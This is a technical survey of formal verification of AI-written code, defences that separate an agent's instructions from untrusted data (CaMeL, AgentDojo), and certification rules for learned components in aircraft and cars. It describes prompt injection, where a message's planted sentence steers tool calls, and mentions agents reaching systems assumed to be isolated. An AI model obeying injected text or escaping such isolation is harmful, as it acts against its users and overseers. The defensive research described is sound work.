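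A few months later, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems for the benchmark's 1,007 problems, at a median cost of $1.20 each. Its conditions were easier than those of the earlier models, which had one attempt. Opus 5.5 could run Lean without limit and submit each proof up to 40 times, although 71% passed on the first submission. The researchers also work for the company that makes the verifier they tested. Switching from Verus to Lean probably explains little of the improvement, because Opus 5.5 failed on only one of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs when the researchers reran the benchmark's own Verus task on them.

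The kernel's guarantee is the same no matter who or what wrote the proof, so engineers can also try a cheap model first. In a second run, OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 Luna proved 1,146 of the theorems and Opus 5.5 proved the other 179. The recorded cost fell from $1,792 to $643.

Larger programs remain difficult for agents. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write the code and proofs for 43 software projects, each with several modules. The best agent completed 27 projects, and 10 were completed by no agent. Many of the unsolved specifications concerned several modules at once. Agents also rewrote one part of a program in ways that broke proofs elsewhere. Proofs that rely only on contracts would still hold after such a change if the new part refined the old one, but Lean proofs can also use the details of a function's definition.

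### Whether the specification says what was meant

The kernel can't check whether a specification matches what the user wanted. Suppose a user wants the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is at least 0, a program may return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. If it requires a result at least as large as every number in the list, the program may return 100. The specification also has to require that the result is in the list.

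Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny code and the system translates it into Python. On a standard set of 164 programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no "ensures" clause. For those programs, Dafny had proved properties such as termination but no general statement about the result, which shows how little "verified" can mean. The example in the system's prompt also lacked an "ensures" clause, so the finding doesn't show how well models can write specifications.

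In Vempaty and colleagues' system, every program had to be proved to meet a guarantee that referred to a separately written specification. Still, 11.5% of 1,080 fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 14.8% of 1,545 failed on VeriContest problems. Vempaty and colleagues caution that errors in translation or in the tests may explain some of these failures. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed the tests, only 535 also passed the benchmark's full set of checks, which includes running the stated guarantee on wrong answers to see whether it rejects them. Most of the programs that gave right answers therefore seem to have had faulty specifications.

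Running a specification on known right and wrong answers is a good check where possible. Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate the benchmark's specifications in another form, and validated 658 of the 1,007 restated versions by running them on such answers. An agent reviewed the rest, but for two groups totalling 178 specifications it examined only a sample of 40. It found no errors. These checks mostly show that the restated specifications agree with the originals, so they also depend on the experts who reviewed the originals.

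Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, or that the reference program violates it. These proofs revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed. They are less useful for catching specifications that are too weak, because those are easy to satisfy.

An existing program can also serve as the specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents write a faster version of a program and prove that it is equivalent to the original, much as chip designers use equivalence checking. This gives the agents an exact target, but the new version inherits any mistakes in the old one. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that agents wrote and verified, and estimates that the cost of this level of assurance fell by a factor of 20 to 40. Test data, trials against other implementations and human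 review of the specifications revealed some defects that the verifier had missed.

### Separating instructions from untrusted data

No program can check whether an email reply is the right one, so for many agents engineers have to limit what the model can do rather than check its output. An agent that handles email receives the user's instructions and the messages as one stream of text. A message can contain a sentence that looks like an instruction, and the model may follow it, which security researchers call prompt injection. A stranger's message can therefore influence which tool the agent calls, whereas the parts of a circuit affect one another only through the connections in the design.

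CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, removes this influence. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but none of the untrusted data, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary hand-written software, runs the plan and makes all the tool calls.
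3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools. This model returns a value, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a hand-written policy examines the labels and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting at 3 p.m. The plan is to read the channel, extract the address, and send the message, and nothing in the channel can add another step. Someone could still post a false address there, so the policy may block messages to any address that didn't come from a trusted source.

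Untrusted text can't change the plan, because the privileged model never reads it. The text can affect only the values in the plan and, through them, which of the plan's branches the interpreter follows. Any value computed from untrusted data is also labeled untrusted, so the interpreter can refuse any call whose arguments come from a forbidden source. As with the fallback architectures, the guarantee doesn't depend on how the learned component behaves, but it does require a correct interpreter, correct labels and suitable policies.

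*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python weakens the guarantee, because features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make information flow hard to analyse. It proposes a purpose-built language for the plans. The guarantee also covers only the agent's actions, so a summary of a dishonest document may be false without breaking any policy.

### The cost of separation

AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. Researchers can plant instructions in the task data to attack the system being tested. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of these attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks.

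Nikolaou and colleagues obtained a less favourable result with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 97 tasks without any attacks. CaMeL completed 49 of them. In 22 tasks the plan didn't accomplish what the user had asked. In at least 17 others a policy blocked the plan, because policies check where a value came from, not whether it is harmful. The researchers didn't run the model without protection, so it is unclear how many tasks it would otherwise have completed. Someone also has to write the policies, and each piece of text that the quarantined model reads requires another model call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, predicts that fewer tasks will be lost as models get better at planning.

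### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't naturally express a rule such as "every ticket the agent opens must later be closed". Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that checks such rules before the agent calls any tool. Their program translates the plan into a finite-state model, and a model checker tests that model against formulas in temporal logic, which engineers also use for shields.

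For the message to Bob, one formula requires that the agent send messages only to trusted recipients. The model checker finds that the third step violates this formula and returns the steps leading to the violation, which the privileged model can use to repair the plan. The translation allows each loop to run any number of times, so the checker may reject some safe plans.

This method could express 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL applies to tool calls in AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts known only when the plan runs. In another test, the checker caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans for an agent that responds to computer security alerts, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the seven rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the comparison shows only that the extra rules work.

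### Contracts for agents

A plan that does nothing violates no security policy, so Nikolaou and colleagues also derive a contract from the user's request. A language model proposes obligations, choosing from ten fixed forms such as "b is allowed only after a". Hand-written code rejects any obligation that names a nonexistent tool and translates the rest into formulas.

In one example, the user asks the agent to check recent transactions and change a password if any look suspicious. A suitable obligation is that changing the password remains possible after the check. If the language model proposed that every run must change the password, the hand-written code would accept the proposal because its form is valid and both tools exist. The model checker would then reject a correct plan. Only the user knows whether the contract has the right meaning, since the code can check only its form.

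CaMeL's design assumes that the user's request and the outputs of certain tools are trustworthy. The interpreter can check that a value came from the user's calendar, but not that the person who wrote the entry was honest.

Zheng and colleagues want engineers to update each contract along with the model and its training data. Some of the assumptions a contract would record, such as a time limit, are easy to check during operation. Others are harder to check, such as the assumption that the current situation resembles the training data. Partly for this reason, Zheng and colleagues would not let a foundation model control a vehicle directly.

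*PerMIT* (2026) shows that some guarantees need no assumption about the model's behaviour. It concerns agents that store information between sessions, and Lean has checked its main theorems about the integrity of this memory. One theorem holds for any strategy the agent might follow. The Lean proofs cover a single-user version, but not the protocol for sharing memory among several users or the probability bounds. Writing the proofs also revealed mistakes in the specification.

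CaMeL's guarantee also assumes that the agent can act only through the interpreter. In 2026, agents under test reached external systems that their designers had assumed were unreachable, so engineers have to verify this isolation. They can test it before deployment and then monitor it, for example by recording every network connection and stopping the agent if one bypasses the interpreter.

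## What certification rules require of learned components

Safety rules for aircraft and cars are compositional. Engineers divide the whole vehicle's safety requirement among its parts, show that each part meets its share, and reuse that evidence when the same part goes into another vehicle.

### Tracing requirements into code

DO-178C is the standard for aircraft software that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart accept. A safety assessment determines the software's level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Developers turn the system requirements into high-level software requirements, and those into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. At levels A to C, they must also trace the code back to these requirements and show that their tests execute every statement.

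If the braking controller were aircraft software, a high-level requirement might be "command full braking when the reported distance is 34 metres or less". The low-level requirement would name the variable and state how often the program compares it with 34, and the code would contain that comparison. A reviewer can check that the comparison is there and that every line of code has a requirement behind it. If the tests never execute some statement, either the tests are incomplete or the code does something the requirements don't call for.

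Developers can write a high-level requirement for the distance estimator too, such as an error of at most 3 metres in stated conditions. But they can't trace it into the network, because nobody can say which of the network's numbers implement it, or which requirement explains a value of 0.0173 in the seventh layer. Code coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% coverage, because a network performs essentially the same calculation on every image.

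At level D, DO-178C requires tests against the high-level requirements, but it doesn't require developers to trace requirements into code or measure structural coverage. The inability to trace requirements into a learned component's code is therefore an obstacle only at levels C, B and A.

### Parts developed before the car exists

Car suppliers often develop a component before they have a customer for it. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls such a component a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes what a future car will require of the component and provide to it, develops the component under those assumptions, and hands them over with the evidence. The carmaker must then check that the assumptions hold in the actual car. If the brake supplier assumed speeds up to 20 metres per second and the carmaker wants 25, one of them has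 to change something and repeat part of the work.

This is an assume-guarantee contract written in prose, and it fails for the estimator at the same point as DO-178C. The supplier can state the 3-metre requirement, but ISO 26262 then expects a software design whose units implement it. The standard also concerns hazards caused by malfunctions, and an estimator that runs exactly as trained but is 10 metres off in low sun has not malfunctioned in that sense. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from such performance limits.

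### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, with its evidence, that a system meets a safety claim. It can combine a proof about one part with test results for another. For the braking system, the top claim could be the contract for the whole system, under which the car stops at least 2 metres from the obstacle in the stated conditions. The argument divides this claim into smaller ones:

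| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The controller commands full braking from a reported 34 m | Proof about the code | A compiler error |
| The car brakes at 8 m/s² or more within 0.2 s | Track tests | Worn tyres |
| The reported distance is within 3 m of the true one | Test drives, records of the training data | Low sun |
| The car detects when a stated condition no longer holds | Tests of the monitors | A condition with no sensor |
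| The claims about the parts imply the top claim | The sum 25 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 34 | A moving obstacle |

The third claim rests on tests, so the top claim can hold only with some probability. Vin and colleagues built a tool that calculates this probability, generates the assurance case automatically, and records which evidence supports which guarantee. When a supplier replaces the estimator, the record shows which conclusions depended on the old one.

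People can also write an assurance case to justify a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and had missed the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft.

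*Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, describes tools that build a system's assurance argument at design time and monitor it during operation. Their simulated emergency braking system approaches a stopped car at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 metres away, and should stop between 1 and 3 metres from it. They trained its distance estimator on 8,160 images with simulated rain of up to 20 on a scale of 100. A second network learned to reconstruct images from the same conditions, and it tends to do badly on unfamiliar images, such as those with heavier rain. For each reconstruction, the monitor calculates the share of calibration images that were reconstructed at least as badly, and it raises an alarm when small shares accumulate. Karsai and colleagues report few false alarms and short delays. The rain changed the images but not the road's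 grip, so the experiment concerns the claim about distance, not the one about braking.

### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance adds a level between the system and its software called the AI/ML constituent, which consists of one or more learned models and the ordinary software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. Engineers assign requirements to the constituent as they would to any other part. Below that level, "learning assurance" replaces tracing requirements to code. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on data it was not trained on.

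Applied to the distance estimator, the main steps would be:

1. Define the operational design domain, which lists the conditions the estimator must handle, with a range and a distribution for each (such as distance, height of the sun and road surface).
2. Derive requirements for the data from this domain, and check that the images are correctly labelled and represent it.
3. Train the network, measure its performance on separate images, and give a numerical bound on how much worse it may do on new ones.
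4. Show that converting the network to run on the vehicle's computer has not degraded it.

Engineers can trace the domain, since a gap in it should show up as a gap in the data. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets these objectives without prescribing how to meet them. They propose tables for defining the domain and acknowledge that their framework covers only some of the objectives.

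Representing a domain takes a lot of data. Five conditions with ten ranges each produce 100,000 combinations, so a million images would average only ten per combination.

EASA also limits where developers may use this evidence. For now it accepts no learned components at levels A or B, and it accepts those trained on unlabeled data (unsupervised learning) only at level D.

The guidance is not law, and EASA applies it through conditions set for individual projects. A November 2025 rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue of the guidance. According to its notice (EASA, 2026), this issue would add reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present, and the consultation closed on 12 August. Neither proposal was final in September 2026, when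 EASA listed both in a conference paper (EASA, 2026).

### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA started with individual applications instead of general guidance. Its first example, from Collins Aerospace, is a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function is at level D, because the pilot makes the decision. Collins submitted a description of the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on a method of compliance for that function.

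Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA wants evidence about the finished model. Applicants should set requirements for how closely the model matches the data, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, that both authorities could recognise. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers supervised learning up to level C, for models that do not change while in operation. The draft treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect. For the distance estimator, this could mean a requirement such as "within 3 metres on at least 99% of test images", which a given network either meets or fails.

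One check in the draft is not compositional. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers have to assess after integration whether the installed model still behaves like the trained one, because they cannot verify this separately for each piece of software or hardware.

The first vote on the draft produced about 1,800 comments. The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft in autumn 2026, with a target of 31 December. The FAA also objects that the standard emphasises the development process more than the deployed model. This matters for the estimator because two networks trained by the same careful process can make different mistakes.

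### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. Engineers derive safety requirements for the learned component from those of the vehicle, then derive requirements for the data, test the component, and plan how to monitor it in use. They have to connect the results in an assurance argument. The document doesn't prescribe a maximum error rate, so the carmaker has to justify its own, for instance with the braking calculation.

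The ISO document is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO reviews after three years and can later turn into a full standard. Its approach is close to EASA's, but it does not rule out learned components at the highest safety levels in advance. The carmaker must argue that the evidence is strong enough for the use.

### Moving the burden to the fallback

ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, describes a run-time assurance architecture like Simplex. Developers must assure the monitor, the switch and the fallback (the standard's term is "recovery function") to the level required for the hazard. They don't have to show that the learned component, which is the complex function in this architecture, behaves correctly.

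This replaces a claim about the network with claims about ordinary software, which DO-178C can handle. As with Simplex, certification still depends on the learned estimator if the monitor gets the distance from it.

Engineers may normally develop an item to a lower level if independent parts protect against its failure, but EASA currently does not allow that reduction for items inside an AI/ML constituent. It is more flexible about AI tools used by approved organisations. In the 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that a tool may need no qualification if its output is fully and independently verified, as when a proof checker checks a language model's proofs.

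### Who answers for a bought component

The EU AI Act places most duties on the provider, the company that puts a high-risk AI system on the market under its own name. Suppose one company sells a pedestrian detector and another builds it into a system that controls traffic lights. The second company is the provider and must show that the whole system conforms to the Act. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to do so. Suppliers that release a component under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

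Article 25 also makes a city the provider, and therefore responsible, if it substantially modifies the traffic-light system or puts its own name on it. The original provider must still cooperate and supply information.

The supplier's duty is weaker than a contract in the engineering sense. The Act requires the detector's maker to help the provider assess the system, but not to guarantee a particular miss rate. The companies have to negotiate any such guarantee themselves.

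The EU AI Act's technical requirements apply to cars and aircraft indirectly, through the EU's vehicle and aviation rules. Articles 25 and 43 therefore don't apply directly to the braking system. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 to bring the Act's requirements into the aviation rules.

The EU AI Act's start dates have also changed. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amended law took effect on 27 July. The duties for listed uses such as traffic control now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

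### Updates planned in advance

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. For example, the provider of a traffic-light system could describe beforehand how its detector will adapt to new crossings and within what limits.

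The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits it with the application for the device, and the FDA reviews both. The plan has three parts:

- The changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with the criteria that the new version must meet.
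- An assessment of the benefits and risks, including the combined effect of all the changes.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain its stroke-detection software on scans from a new type of scanner. Overall accuracy can hide new errors, so the manufacturer can also set a limit on strokes that the old version found but the new one misses, or on errors within each group of patients.

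### Which claims each rule accepts

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Main claim accepted for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | In force | Process evidence and tests; proof, under a supplement on formal methods |
| EASA guidance | Issue 2 in use, Issue 3 proposed | Process evidence on data and training, with statistical bounds |
| FAA project agreements | Case by case | Statistical evidence about the finished model |
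| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Process evidence, with performance tests |
| ISO 26262 | In force | Process evidence, which a trained network cannot fully supply |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | An argument from process and statistical evidence |
| ASTM F3269 | Published | An architectural limit |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties postponed | Process evidence, with tests against thresholds set beforehand |
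| FDA change plans | In use | Statistical evidence for each update, within an approved process |

None of these rules requires a proof that a perception network is right about the world.

### Low criticality and very low failure rates

For functions such as the altitude recommendation, the evidence may well be sufficient. A wrong recommendation mainly wastes fuel, and the pilot can ignore it. The network also replaces a slower algorithm, so engineers can calculate the expected answer for as many test inputs as they like. Werner and colleagues describe another favourable case, in which neural networks compress the large table behind a collision-avoidance system. The compression loses information, but engineers can check the networks against every entry in the table and store corrections for the errors, which they can't do for the distance estimator because it has no such reference.

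The objection concerns life-critical software, whose failure could kill people. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, then at NASA, argued that no feasible amount of testing can establish the failure rates expected of such software. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, engineers need about 3/r hours of testing without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r per hour. The table applies this formula to the usual targets for large passenger aircraft.

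| Level | Effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 342,000 years |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 125 days |

A hundred systems tested in parallel could finish the level C test in about four months, but the level A test would still take more than 3,000 years.

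Defenders of process evidence can reply that conventional software never passed such a test either. The targets apply to failures of aircraft systems, and DO-178C assigns no failure rate to a software level. Authorities accept level A software because developers followed a strict process, and the approach has a good record in service. But much of that process consists of people comparing code with requirements, which they cannot do with a trained network. Good records of the training data do not replace this comparison, because they show how the network was produced, not what it will do on a new image. EASA excludes levels A and B, and the draft standard stops at level C, which suggests that the authorities and the committee share this doubt.

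Experience in service can add evidence, but slowly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 3 million hours, so a year without a failure supports a failure rate of about 10⁻⁶ per hour. It would take ten such years to reach the level B target and a thousand to reach the level A target. If the manufacturer retrains the network, the count starts again unless the manufacturer can show that the old hours still apply to the new version.
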